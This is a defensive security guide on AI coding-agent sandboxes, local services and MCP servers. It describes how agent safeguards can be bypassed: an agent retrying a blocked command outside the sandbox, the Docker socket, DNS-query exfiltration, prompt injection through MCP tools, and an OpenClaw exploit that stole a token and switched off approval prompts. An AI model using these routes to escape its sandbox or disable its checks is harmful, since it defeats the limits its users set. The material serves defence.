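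The benefit shrinks further when a company rents its sandboxes from a third party, because its files are then on another provider's computers, even though the company may control the settings. Buddy's *Claude Managed Agents*, for example, describes sandboxes in Buddy's cloud, where Buddy runs both the program that claims the work and the sandbox for each session.

Running an agent's commands on a company's own machines gives a shell inside its network to a model that reads text from strangers. In Anthropic's cloud, a malicious package can steal the session's copy of the code. On a poorly restricted internal machine, it can also look for databases, unprotected services and other employees' files. A self-hosted sandbox with open network access is therefore more dangerous than a hosted one with a tunnel to a single read-only tool.

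A company that only wants ticket searches should choose the tunnel. Self-hosting makes sense for the billing tests because they need a live database connection and a compiler that can't leave the company's network, but it requires staff to maintain it. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends the hosted version to most enterprises because they then have no infrastructure to run. Security is also a reason to choose the hosted version if a company has nobody to maintain the images and firewall rules.

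### Controlling a local session from a phone

Developers can also steer an agent on their own machine from another device. Claude Code's Remote Control connects a session on a laptop to a phone app or browser. The agent's loop and commands still run on the laptop, where the files also stay, so the laptop has to stay on. It polls Anthropic for messages over outgoing HTTPS.

Remote Control uses the developer's normal setup, including local tool servers, and adds no sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer has to approve most commands, but an approved shell command can write anywhere the developer's user account can. In auto mode, the default for new terminal sessions, a separate model reviews actions instead. Someone who takes over the developer's Claude account may therefore be able to direct an agent with the developer's own access to the laptop.

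Anthropic limits this risk with several short-lived credentials and a feature called Trusted Devices, which is off by default. When it is on, viewing or steering a session requires a device the user has enrolled and a sign-in no more than 18 hours old. The user can renew the sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. Turning the feature on doesn't protect sessions that are already running until the user restarts them.

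Trusted Devices makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't protect against a malicious README that the agent reads on the laptop. The developer should turn on Claude Code's command sandbox before using Remote Control for work with untrusted code. Anthropic stores the transcript while Remote Control is connected, although execution stays local. Companies that don't want the transcript stored can disable Remote Control.

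### Editors connected to a remote machine

Remote-development editors are meant to work the other way round, with the person working on a laptop and the commands running on a remote machine. Remote-SSH, a VS Code extension, installs a server program on the remote machine, which communicates with the editor on the laptop over a two-way connection. *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, an article on the hosting company Fly.io's site, explains that this program can browse and edit files on the remote machine, start shells and keep itself running. Microsoft advises using Remote-SSH only with trusted machines.

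Calif describes an attack in which a malicious extension on the server uses ordinary editor features to open a terminal on the laptop and run commands in it. The attack works with the default settings of VS Code and Cursor, an editor based on VS Code.

Calif proposes that the editor prompt the user for approval before a remote extension opens a local terminal or types into one. This would block the attack Calif demonstrated, but Calif expects that others exist. It also says Microsoft has indicated that it won't change the extension to provide full isolation. Monitoring the editor's files on the server is a weak substitute, because an attacker who controls the server can interfere with the monitoring.

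When a server runs an agent on untrusted code, the developer can connect through a plain SSH terminal with SSH agent forwarding turned off and exchange changes through git. This gives the server far fewer ways to act on the laptop, but the developer still has to review the code before running it locally. If the work needs a full editor, the developer can run one in a separate virtual machine with no personal files or saved logins. A compromised server could still take over that virtual machine, so the virtual machine should reach only the parts of the company's internal network that the work requires.

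## Letting sandboxed commands reach services on the same machine

When an agent runs on a developer's laptop, its commands share the machine with the test database, Docker and everything else the developer has running. A sandbox cuts the commands off from these services, so a test suite that needs the database fails. The developer then has to allow access to that one service. Claude Code and Codex both have settings for this, but several of those settings allow access to far more than the database.

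### How a sandboxed command reaches the network

Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through the proxy outside the sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code blocks every other route by starting commands in a network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces with no link to the real ones. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in system for restricting programs, to block all connections except the one to the proxy.

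Suppose the agent runs `pip install requests`, which downloads a Python package from pypi.org. Going by the description from Anthropic, the request travels as follows:

1. Claude Code puts the proxy's address in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`.
2. `pip` reads the variables and sends the proxy a request to connect to pypi.org.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with the developer's allowed and denied domains. If neither list covers it, the permission mode determines what happens. In manual mode, the developer gets a prompt.
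4. The proxy looks up the address behind the name and refuses to connect if the name resolves only to local addresses.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it.

Programs that ignore the environment variables, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't reach anything outside the sandbox, even an allowed host. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, such as `ping`, can't leave the sandbox either.

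In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. This tightly limits how long access lasts, although a model makes the decision instead of a person.

Commands inside the sandbox can run without approval, and Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer permission prompts in its internal use. The sandbox's limits therefore replace much of the developer's review, and a hostile command can use any opening in those limits without anyone reading it first.

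### Addresses that need their own rules

A list of allowed hostnames is not enough, because a domain's owner chooses which address it resolves to. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so its connections to 127.0.0.1 reach the laptop's real services. An attacker who controls an allowed domain, or one subdomain under an allowed wildcard, can point that name at 127.0.0.1 and have a hostile command request it. The check on the resolved address is meant to stop this.

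Loopback services are attractive targets because many require no password. Their developers assumed that only programs the user trusts could connect. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger, which a sandboxed command could use to act outside the sandbox.

The private ranges (10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16) cover the other machines on a home or company network, such as routers and internal wikis. Some of these also accept requests from anyone who can reach them. But a company's package server usually has a private address too, so blocking the ranges can stop legitimate work.

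The metadata address, 169.254.169.254, also needs a rule, because programs on a rented cloud machine can get the machine's credentials there. Nothing normally answers at that address on a laptop, but many developers run a "local" agent on a cloud workstation. A rule that covers only the three private ranges misses the address, which is in the link-local range, 169.254.0.0/16.

Unix sockets have file paths instead of hostnames, so a list of domains can't cover them. A network namespace doesn't block them either if the socket file is visible to the command. On Linux, Claude Code relies on an optional filter that prevents commands from creating Unix sockets. The filter can't inspect socket paths, so according to Anthropic, a developer can only allow all Unix sockets or none. Anthropic also says the sandbox doesn't block them without the filter. On macOS, the developer can allow individual paths.

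The Docker service usually runs with administrator rights and takes instructions over `/var/run/docker.sock`. A sandboxed command that can connect to this socket can tell Docker to start a container with the machine's disk attached, and then read or change the files on it. The container runs outside the sandbox, so none of the sandbox's limits apply. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to Codex's newer settings, advises allowing sockets sparingly but uses this one in its sample configuration, so a developer who copies the sample loses most of the sandbox's protection.

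### Claude Code and Codex compared

The two products use similar parts but treat local addresses differently.

| Situation | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer changes anything | No sandbox | A sandbox with no network access |
| An allowed name resolves to 127.0.0.1 | Refuses, unless the developer also allows that address | Refuses, unless `allow_local_binding` is on |
| An allowed name resolves to 10.20.30.50 | Connects | Refuses, unless `allow_local_binding` is on |
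| Narrowest exception for a local service | One address and one port | One address or `localhost`, on every port |
| Unix sockets | By path on macOS, all or none on Linux | By path on macOS, unavailable through the proxy elsewhere |
| The sandbox can't start or can't enforce the settings | Runs commands without a sandbox by default | Refuses to run the command |

Codex has the safer defaults, but a developer can easily undo them by accident. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound connections. The proxy is off by default, and the domain rules have no effect until the developer enables it.

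#### Names on the company network

Suppose the company keeps its own Python packages at `packages.example.corp`, which resolves to 10.20.30.50. In Claude Code, the developer adds that name to the allowed domains and the download works. Codex blocks the download even when the name is on its list. The developer can allow the address 10.20.30.50 instead, but an HTTPS download by address will usually fail because the server's certificate is for the name. Otherwise the developer has to turn on `allow_local_binding`, which removes this block for every other allowed name as well.

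Codex's rule protects better against an attacker who controls an allowed domain, because the attacker can't direct the proxy to an internal server. Claude Code's rule seems to allow that for private addresses, though not for loopback or metadata addresses. Claude Code's rule is more convenient inside a company, and a developer can reduce the risk by listing exact names instead of wildcards.

#### Exceptions for one local service

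In Claude Code, an entry such as `127.0.0.1:5432` permits one port, while an entry without a port permits every service on that address. Codex strips simple port numbers from its rules, so an exception for `127.0.0.1` covers every port. It requires an exact exception for a local address, and a wildcard never permits access to one.

The settings `allowLocalBinding` in Claude Code and `allow_local_binding` in Codex have nearly the same name but different effects. Claude Code's version works only on macOS, where it lets commands listen on ports and connect directly to any port on localhost. Codex's version disables the check on local and private addresses.

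#### Ways around the address check

Claude Code applies its address check to hostnames. If a command requests an IP address directly, the allowed domains and the permission mode determine whether the request goes through. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most approvals, Claude Code normally allows hosts that aren't on the allowed list, so a command on a cloud workstation could request 169.254.169.254. The developer can prevent this by turning on `strictAllowlist`, which refuses everything outside the list in every mode, or by adding the address to the denied domains.

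Claude Code also skips the check when it sends traffic through a company proxy, because the proxy looks up the hostname. The proxy then has to refuse loopback and metadata addresses itself.

Codex resolves each hostname before allowing it and blocks the request if the lookup fails. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because DNS rebinding can still defeat it, as it can with webhook checks. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to also restrict outgoing traffic with a firewall.

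#### Why OpenAI turns local access on

OpenAI (2026) turns on `allow_local_binding` in the settings it published from its own Codex deployment. According to a comment in the file, this is to let Codex interact with localhost. OpenAI doesn't explain further, but a team might have good reasons to do this. An agent that changes a web application often has to start it and load a page to see whether the change worked. Integration tests need databases and message queues, and internal services have names that resolve to private addresses.

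On macOS, the setting also affects DNS. Some tools ignore the proxy and send their own DNS queries, which the sandbox used to block. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* records a change in April 2026 that lets commands send DNS queries directly to port 53 on other machines, but only when `allow_local_binding` is on. A DNS query can carry data in the name it looks up, and the domain's owner can read that data. A hostile command could use such queries to send out a password without going through the domain rules.

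OpenAI combines local access with other controls. Its network policy requires approval for unfamiliar domains, and its security team receives logs of what the proxy allowed and refused. These controls cover little of what a command does to a service on the laptop. Before allowing local access, a team should list the programs that listen for connections on its developers' machines and check that each one requires a login.

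### Giving the billing tests a database

Suppose the developer now runs Claude Code on the laptop to fix the billing bug. The tests need packages from PyPI, Python's public package registry, and access to a PostgreSQL database at 127.0.0.1, port 5432. `pip` reaches PyPI through the proxy, so the developer only has to add `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` to the list of allowed domains.

The database connection fails. On Linux, 127.0.0.1 inside the sandbox is the command's own loopback address, and nothing is listening there. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks the connection. After the error, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer would normally get a prompt first, but a rule that allows `pytest` commands also approves the retry without one. The test suite and every package it imports could then run with the developer's full access.

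The developer has better options, and they expose very different amounts.

| Option in Claude Code | Where it works | What a hostile command can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for `127.0.0.1:5432` | Only for programs that use the proxy | The database server |
| A rule for PostgreSQL's Unix socket | macOS | The database server |
| A database inside the sandbox | Linux | Only the temporary database |
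| `allowLocalBinding` | macOS | Every port on localhost |
| Running the tests outside the sandbox | macOS and Linux | Anything the developer's account can reach |

#### A rule for one port

The entry `127.0.0.1:5432` has no effect on its own for most database drivers, because they never contact the proxy. For these cases, Anthropic suggests proxychains, a program that intercepts another program's connections and sends them to a proxy. Proxychains is an extra component that can fail, so the developer has to test it with the particular driver.

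Even when the rule works, it gives access to the whole database server. If the same server holds a copy of the production data, the tests can read that too unless their login prevents it. A PostgreSQL superuser can also make the server run programs outside the sandbox. Some installers make the developer's account a superuser, so using that login for tests lets hostile code escape the sandbox. The tests should have a separate login that owns the test database, can't open other databases and has no administrator rights.

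Codex's closest equivalent is an exception for `127.0.0.1`, which opens the other ports too. The proxy applies this exception, so it is unlikely to help a database driver that ignores the proxy.

#### PostgreSQL's Unix socket

PostgreSQL can also accept connections on a Unix socket. On macOS, where the socket is often `/tmp/.s.PGSQL.5432`, a developer can add its path to `allowUnixSockets` and point the tests at the socket. This doesn't make any other local service reachable, and the driver doesn't need the proxy.

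The test login matters just as much here, because PostgreSQL can be set to accept local users by their operating-system account name, without a password. A sandboxed command runs under the developer's account, so it could log in as the developer. The developer should require a password on the socket and give the tests only the restricted login.

On Linux, the same approach would require giving commands access to every Unix socket, including Docker's and `ssh-agent`'s, which is too much access just to reach one database. On WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, it would also let commands start Windows programs outside the sandbox.

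Codex's proxy connects to a Unix socket when a program names the socket's path in a header of an HTTP request. This works with Docker, which accepts HTTP requests, but not with ordinary PostgreSQL drivers, which use PostgreSQL's own protocol and can't send such a header.

#### A database inside the sandbox

On Linux, a command can listen on its own loopback address and connect to servers it has started. The tests can therefore bring their own database:

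```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -e
data=$(mktemp -d)
initdb -D "$data" -U test --auth=trust
pg_ctl -D "$data" -l "$data/log" -w start \
  -o "-p 5432 -c listen_addresses=127.0.0.1 -c unix_socket_directories=''"
trap 'pg_ctl -D "$data" -m fast stop' EXIT
createdb -h 127.0.0.1 -U test billing_test
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://test@127.0.0.1:5432/billing_test \
  pytest tests/billing
```

The script creates an empty database in a temporary directory, starts it, runs the tests and stops it. All of this has to happen in a single command because each sandboxed command has its own loopback address, so tests run in a separate command could not connect to the database. The script also turns off PostgreSQL's Unix socket, which the sandbox's filter would block.

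The database has no password, which is acceptable because only this command can reach it and it holds only test data. The most a hostile package can do with the temporary database is delete it. Each run takes a few extra seconds to start, plus the time to load any test records.

This is the best choice on Linux when the tests can create their own data. On macOS, a command can't listen on a port unless `allowLocalBinding` is on, and that setting opens every port on localhost. A Mac user can connect through PostgreSQL's Unix socket instead, or run Claude Code and a test database together in a virtual machine.

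#### Running the tests outside the sandbox

Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox, and Codex has rules for the same purpose. OpenAI says such rules are often a better fit than broadly expanding access. That is true for a command that does one fixed thing, but it is poor advice for a test suite, because the agent writes the tests and can make them do anything.

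Claude can edit any script in the project directory, so Anthropic recommends adding a prompt for each run and reviewing the script at each prompt. But the script may do nothing except start `pytest`, which runs hundreds of files and packages that nobody will reread each time.

Docker raises a similar problem when PostgreSQL runs in a container. An exception for `docker compose` lets Claude edit the file that defines the containers and then start them with new settings outside the sandbox. It is safer for the developer to start the database before the session, so that the agent needs no Docker commands.

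Read-only commands can also expose sensitive data. OpenAI's internal rules let Codex run `kubectl get` outside the sandbox to inspect Kubernetes. If the login has broad enough permissions, that command can also print stored passwords, so the login needs its own limits.

### Hiding credentials from sandboxed commands

By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read most files on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials in the home directory. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name them. A credential that the commands never need should have the mode `deny`, which stops them from reading the file or removes the environment variable.

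Some credentials have to work without being visible. Suppose the tests download sample invoices from a private GitHub repository, using a token in the variable `GH_TOKEN`. With the mode `mask`, the process is as follows:

1. Claude Code replaces the token with a placeholder that is valid only for the session.
2. The command sends the placeholder to `api.github.com` as if it were the token.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, puts the real token in place of the placeholder, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
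4. If the command sends the placeholder to any host not named for that token, the host receives only the placeholder.

These settings mask the token and permit only the registry and GitHub:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "strictAllowlist": true,
      "allowedDomains": [
        "pypi.org:443",
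        "files.pythonhosted.org:443",
        "api.github.com:443"
      ],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "GH_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Masking rules belong in the developer's own settings file. Claude Code ignores them in a repository's settings, because otherwise a malicious repository could have the proxy send the token to a host of its choice. `injectHosts` is optional, but without it the proxy inserts the token in requests to every allowed domain. `tlsTerminate` lets the proxy decrypt traffic, which Anthropic still labels experimental. Without `tlsTerminate`, GitHub receives the placeholder instead of the token and rejects the request.

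Masking prevents a hostile package from stealing the token and using it later, but not from using it during the session. The package can send its own requests to `api.github.com`, and the proxy will add the real token to them. SSH agent forwarding has the same weakness. The token should therefore have only read access to that one repository.

A named host could also return the secret. If its reply includes the request headers, as a debugging page might, the real token might end up inside the sandbox. This is a reason to name only hosts whose behaviour the developer knows.

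Tests can't log in to PostgreSQL with a masked password, because the proxy inserts secrets only in web requests and the database driver would send the placeholder instead. One of Anthropic's examples masks the password inside a `DATABASE_URL` variable, which hides it from commands that only read the rest of the address. The tests need a real password for an account with few rights, or a temporary database that requires no password.

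If the pattern used for partial masking finds no secret in the value, Claude Code warns by default and leaves the real value readable. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` hides the whole value instead. On macOS, Claude Code makes a masked file unreadable rather than showing a placeholder, so tools that log in with that file stop working.

### What the sandbox doesn't cover

#### Tools that run outside it

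Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands. The tools that read and edit files, the tool that fetches web pages, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. Blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop Claude from opening it with the Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the WebFetch tool either. Codex's permission profiles likewise don't cover MCP servers, app connectors or browser tools, which have other controls.

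An MCP server can make network rules pointless by giving the agent another way to reach a blocked service. Suppose the developer has denied sandboxed commands access to port 5432 but has also installed an MCP server that runs SQL queries on the database on that port. A prompt injection can still reach the database by getting the agent to call the MCP server. The developer therefore has to restrict that server's database login as strictly as the login the tests use.

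Claude Code's sandbox prevents a command from adding such a tool by blocking changes to the project's `.mcp.json` file and hook settings, even if the developer has made the rest of the directory writable. Turning off file isolation removes this protection.

#### Commands that fall back to running without a sandbox

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off the unsandboxed retry that caused trouble with the billing tests. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a required program is missing, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. The configuration above sets both options. On Windows outside WSL2, Claude Code has no sandbox, so it exits at startup if `failIfUnavailable` is on.

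These settings don't cancel the exceptions in `excludedCommands`. A developer who added a broad exception months ago for another project may still have it in the same settings file.

#### Allowed domains that accept uploads

The npm registry for JavaScript packages uses the same hostname for downloads and publishing, so a command allowed to install packages can also publish them. A hostile command could use an attacker's npm account to publish the project's source code as a package. PyPI receives uploads at `upload.pypi.org`, so an allowlist entry for `pypi.org` doesn't permit them, but a wildcard entry for `*.pypi.org` would.

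Codex's proxy has a "limited" mode that permits only the request methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read data. This mode could suit a package registry, but OpenAI's description says in one place that the proxy blocks encrypted requests unless it can decrypt them, and in another that it does not restrict them. Developers should test the mode with an HTTPS upload before relying on it.

A company can also put its own read-only copy of the registry on the internal network and allow connections only to that copy. The copy needs no permission to publish packages, and the company can exclude packages it has rejected.

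#### A boundary around the whole agent

Earlier versions of Claude Code enforced some of these proxy rules less strictly, so developers should keep the software up to date and not rely on the proxy alone for protection.

For untrusted code, the developer can run Claude Code itself in a container with no network interface. Its only way out is a proxy on the laptop, reached through a Unix socket that the developer mounts into the container. The file tools and the local MCP servers that Claude Code starts also run inside the container, so the proxy can restrict domains, insert credentials and log requests for all of them. The test database can run in the same container, which solves the macOS problem with local ports.

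This takes more work to set up, and a careless mount can remove the protection. The container should receive the project directory and the proxy's socket, but not the home directory or Docker's socket. If a tool inside needs Docker, the developer can give it a separate virtual machine with its own Docker service, where a hostile container can't reach the laptop's files.

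## Protecting a service that listens on the user's machine

The developer's browser can also reach services on the laptop, and it runs code from every website the developer visits. Suppose the developer has written an MCP server that installs test builds on the attached phone. The server listens on 127.0.0.1, port 8765, and has no password because other computers can't connect to that address. A web page open in the developer's browser may still be able to use the server to install software on the phone.

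### Why a loopback address doesn't identify the caller

If a service listens on a loopback address, each connection comes from the same machine, but the caller could be the developer's agent, a malicious package, another user's program or a browser tab.

Browsers restrict web pages through the same-origin policy. An origin is a scheme, hostname and port, such as `http://localhost:8765`. A page can send some requests to other origins, but it normally can't read the replies unless the other server allows it. MCP requests contain JSON, so the browser first checks whether the server allows such requests from that page. Most local servers don't, so the browser blocks the request. Attackers have two common ways around this policy.

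#### WebSocket connections from other sites

A WebSocket is a connection that lets a page and a server send each other messages at any time. Browsers don't apply the same-origin policy to WebSockets, so the server has to check the `Origin` header, which the browser sets to the page's origin, and refuse unfamiliar sites. If the phone server accepted WebSockets without this check, a page at `https://evil.example` could connect to `ws://localhost:8765`, call the installation tool and read the result.

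#### DNS rebinding

Attackers can use DNS rebinding against browsers as well as webhook senders. Van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, describes the method, which would work against the phone server as follows:

1. The developer opens a link to `http://evil.example:8765`. The attacker's DNS server returns the address of a public web server and tells the browser to keep that answer for only a few seconds.
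2. The page loads, and its script waits for the answer to expire.
3. The script sends a request to `http://evil.example:8765/mcp`.
4. The browser looks up the name again. The attacker's DNS server now returns 127.0.0.1, so the browser connects to the phone server.
5. The scheme, hostname and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply as if it came from the page's own site.

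The server can reject the request by accepting only its own names in the `Host` header, which still contains `evil.example:8765`. The sandbox proxy's address checks don't help here because the browser doesn't use that proxy.

### Two separate flaws in OpenClaw

A WebSocket server called the gateway manages OpenClaw, the agent from the Raspberry Pi case, and passes commands to paired devices. It listens on a loopback address by default. In early 2026, researchers reported two attacks in which a web page could take over the gateway. The attacks relied on different mistakes, and OpenClaw fixed them in different versions.

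#### A link that gave away the token

The first flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the gateway's web dashboard. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the dashboard accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, and sent the user's stored login token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and receive the token when the user clicked it.

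The attacker still couldn't connect directly to a gateway on the user's loopback address. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes an attack that connected through the victim's browser instead. A script on the attacker's page opened a WebSocket to the local gateway, which didn't check the `Origin` header, and logged in with the stolen token. The token also had permission to change the safety settings, so the script turned off approval prompts, moved commands out of their container and ran a command on the victim's computer.

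The dashboard treated a gateway address in a link as the user's own choice. Listening only on loopback did not protect the gateway, because the victim's browser connected to both the attacker's server and the gateway. Since version 2026.1.29, the user has to confirm a new address before the dashboard connects.

#### Unlimited password guesses

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes the second attack, in which a web page connects to the local gateway and guesses its password, so it doesn't need a stolen token. The gateway limited failed logins from other machines, but it neither limited nor logged those from local connections. Oasis Security's script, running in an ordinary browser, made hundreds of guesses a second.

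After guessing the password, the script registered itself as a new device. A user normally has to approve a new device, but the gateway approved local ones automatically. The script could then give the agent instructions, read logs and run commands on paired devices.

The failed assumption here was that a local connection must come from the user's own software. According to OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the fix in version 2026.2.25 covers all three weaknesses. The gateway now checks the origin of more browser connections, limits their password guesses even when they are local, and no longer pairs them silently. Users who had installed only the January fix were still vulnerable to this attack.

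According to OSV, the attack tracked as CVE-2026-32025 worked only if the gateway used a password instead of a token and the attacker could guess that password. Oasis Security therefore overstates the danger when it says that any website could take control. For users with a weak password, though, opening a malicious page was enough.

### The same weaknesses in MCP software

In December 2025, the official MCP libraries for TypeScript and Python both received advisories for leaving DNS rebinding protection off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414* covers the TypeScript library before version 1.24.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python library before 1.23.0. A server was vulnerable if it used HTTP on localhost, required no login and ran without the protection turned on. Servers that communicate through standard input and output were unaffected.

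The Python library now turns the protection on for servers built with FastMCP, its simpler interface, if their host is set to `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`. Developers who use the library's lower-level parts still have to configure it themselves.

The Python library's WebSocket support had no such protection until 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) notes that this support was never part of the MCP standard and that developers had to choose to add it to their applications, so the gap probably affected few servers. Version 1.28.1 can check the `Host` and `Origin` headers, but the check is off by default, so upgrading adds no protection until the developer turns it on in the settings.

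CVE-2026-11624 concerns Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases (CIRCL, *CVE-2026-11624*). Before version 0.25.0, users couldn't restrict which hostnames the server accepted (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-11624*, 2026). That version added a list of allowed hosts alongside the list of allowed origins, but both lists accept everything by default, and the server only prints a warning at startup. Google chose this default to avoid breaking existing installations, but it is a poor one for a program that queries databases, because nobody may see the warning if a script starts the server.

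The new lists didn't fully protect one older connection method either. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) reports that the developers left in a fixed header that let pages from any site read replies. A test of this protection should therefore cover every connection method the server supports, including those kept for old clients.

### Local servers that end up on the internet

Many MCP servers are meant to run on one machine or a trusted network, but a single setting can expose them to the internet. A server that listens on `0.0.0.0` accepts connections on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. If the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can connect.

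In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues counted remote MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 possible servers. They then sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid response. In a manual check of 100, only one was not an MCP server.

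Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) required no login. Most of those the researchers examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, which its operators had exposed by mistake.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) used eleven sources in July, including package registries and public records of website certificates, and confirmed 640 servers. Of the 414 he tested, 91.8 percent didn't use OAuth. Some servers use API keys instead, so those without OAuth weren't necessarily open. He also found that 41.6 percent of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, so these counts go out of date quickly.

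The totals are hard to compare with each other or with Censys's 21,000, because each team searched differently. No internet scan can count servers that listen only on loopback, so the number of laptops with a vulnerable local server is unknown.

### Choosing the safest way to connect

#### No listener

The best defence is for the client to start the phone server itself and exchange messages with it over stdio, because web pages and other programs then have no port to connect to. This also works through an outbound tunnel if a hosted agent needs the phone.

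With stdio, each client normally starts its own copy of the server. If an editor and a terminal agent both need the phone, the two copies may try to control it at the same time.

#### A Unix socket

If several programs have to share one server, a Unix socket is the next best choice. Web pages can't open Unix sockets, which rules out both browser attacks. The developer should put the socket in a directory that only their account can open. On Linux and macOS, this means setting the directory's permissions to `700`.

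This keeps out other users of the machine but not other programs running under the developer's account, as the Raspberry Pi case showed. A server with dangerous tools should require a token even on a Unix socket, and the developer should keep that token away from programs that don't need it.

#### A loopback port with several checks

Some services need a port because their users open them in a browser or because a client supports only HTTP. The server should listen on 127.0.0.1 rather than `0.0.0.0` and check the headers of every request before doing anything else:

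| Caller | `Host` header | `Origin` header | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone server's own web page | `localhost:8765` | `http://localhost:8765` | Nothing, as intended |
| A WebSocket from another site | `localhost:8765` | `https://evil.example` | The `Origin` check |
| A page that uses DNS rebinding | `evil.example:8765` | `http://evil.example:8765`, or none | The `Host` check |
| A malicious program on the laptop | Anything it chooses | Anything it chooses, or none | Only a login |

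In the Python library, the settings for the phone server would be:

```python
TransportSecuritySettings(
    enable_dns_rebinding_protection=True,
    allowed_hosts=["127.0.0.1:8765", "localhost:8765"],
    allowed_origins=["http://localhost:8765"],
)
```

The server has to compare the whole origin. Van Ieperen describes driver software from the computer maker ASUS that checked only whether the origin contained `driverhub.asus.com`. An attacker could pass the check with a site called `driverhub.asus.com.evil.com`.

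#### A random token

Header checks don't stop other programs on the laptop, because a program that isn't a browser can send any headers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that log in to Slack or Amazon's cloud once, when they start, and then carry out requests from any caller. A program with no Slack password could read messages through such a server. The server therefore has to authenticate its callers in addition to logging in to the service itself.

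A random token does this much better than a password. At 500 guesses a second, which is consistent with Oasis Security's "hundreds", an attacker could try a dictionary of one million passwords in about 33 minutes. A 128-bit token has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 2 × 10²⁸ years. In Python, `secrets.token_urlsafe(16)` creates such a token.

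Attackers who can't guess a token will try to steal it. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's Mac app used to put the gateway's token and password in the dashboard's web address, and that the dashboard then saved the token in the browser's permanent storage. The browser can keep web addresses in its history, and any script running on the dashboard's page can read that storage. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26505* reports that the dashboard now keeps the token in memory for the current tab only.

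The phone server can store its token in a file that only the developer's account can read. The developer should also block sandboxed commands from reading this file.

Clients should also send the token only to a server address taken from their own settings, never from a link, a tool's output or the model. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw from July in which the model could choose a loopback address and OpenClaw would send the gateway's credentials there. A hostile program listening on another port could have collected them if a prompt injection had supplied its address.

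#### Limits on guesses, pairing and permissions

If the service has to accept a password, its limit on failed attempts must also apply to local callers. At five guesses a minute, trying all one million passwords in the dictionary would take about 139 days instead of 33 minutes. But a hostile page could use up those five guesses every minute and lock the developer out. The service should check the origin before the password, so that it rejects such a page without counting the attempt.

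A new device should need the user's approval even after it has logged in. The approval request should appear in the service's own app or terminal, not on the page asking for access. Showing the same short code on the new device and in the request helps the user tell which device they are approving.

The everyday token shouldn't allow changes to these protections. In depthfirst's attack, an attacker could use the stolen token to switch off the approval prompts that were meant to limit the damage. Changing these protections should require a separate confirmation that a program can't give through the same connection.

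### What browser permission prompts cover

Browsers have begun to ask users for permission before letting a public website connect to their machine or local network. MDN's *Local network access* describes one permission for loopback addresses and another for the local network. The restrictions apply to ordinary web requests, WebSockets and some newer types of connection.

Chrome introduced the prompts in version 142, in October 2025, but they didn't cover WebSockets at first. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) announced WebSocket coverage for version 147, and Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* confirms that Chrome enforced it from April 2026. CyberInsider reports that Firefox turned on its prompts for desktop users in version 153 and extended them to WebSockets in version 154. MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) dates the latter release to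 18 August.

Safari didn't enforce these restrictions as of May 2026, according to Visualware. Proskuryakov (2018) requested such a block in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, in *Prevent websites from talking to loopback interface (127.0.0.1, localhost)*, and the request was still open in August 2026. Chrome's prompts also don't work in Android WebView, which apps use to display web pages. Company administrators can approve sites in advance or temporarily turn the restrictions off.

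A current version of Chrome or Firefox would have shown a prompt before Oasis Security's script could guess any passwords. The browser wouldn't have stopped the OpenClaw dashboard from sending away its token, because its restrictions don't cover connections from a local page to a public server. It would have shown the prompt only when the attacker's page tried to use the token on the local gateway.

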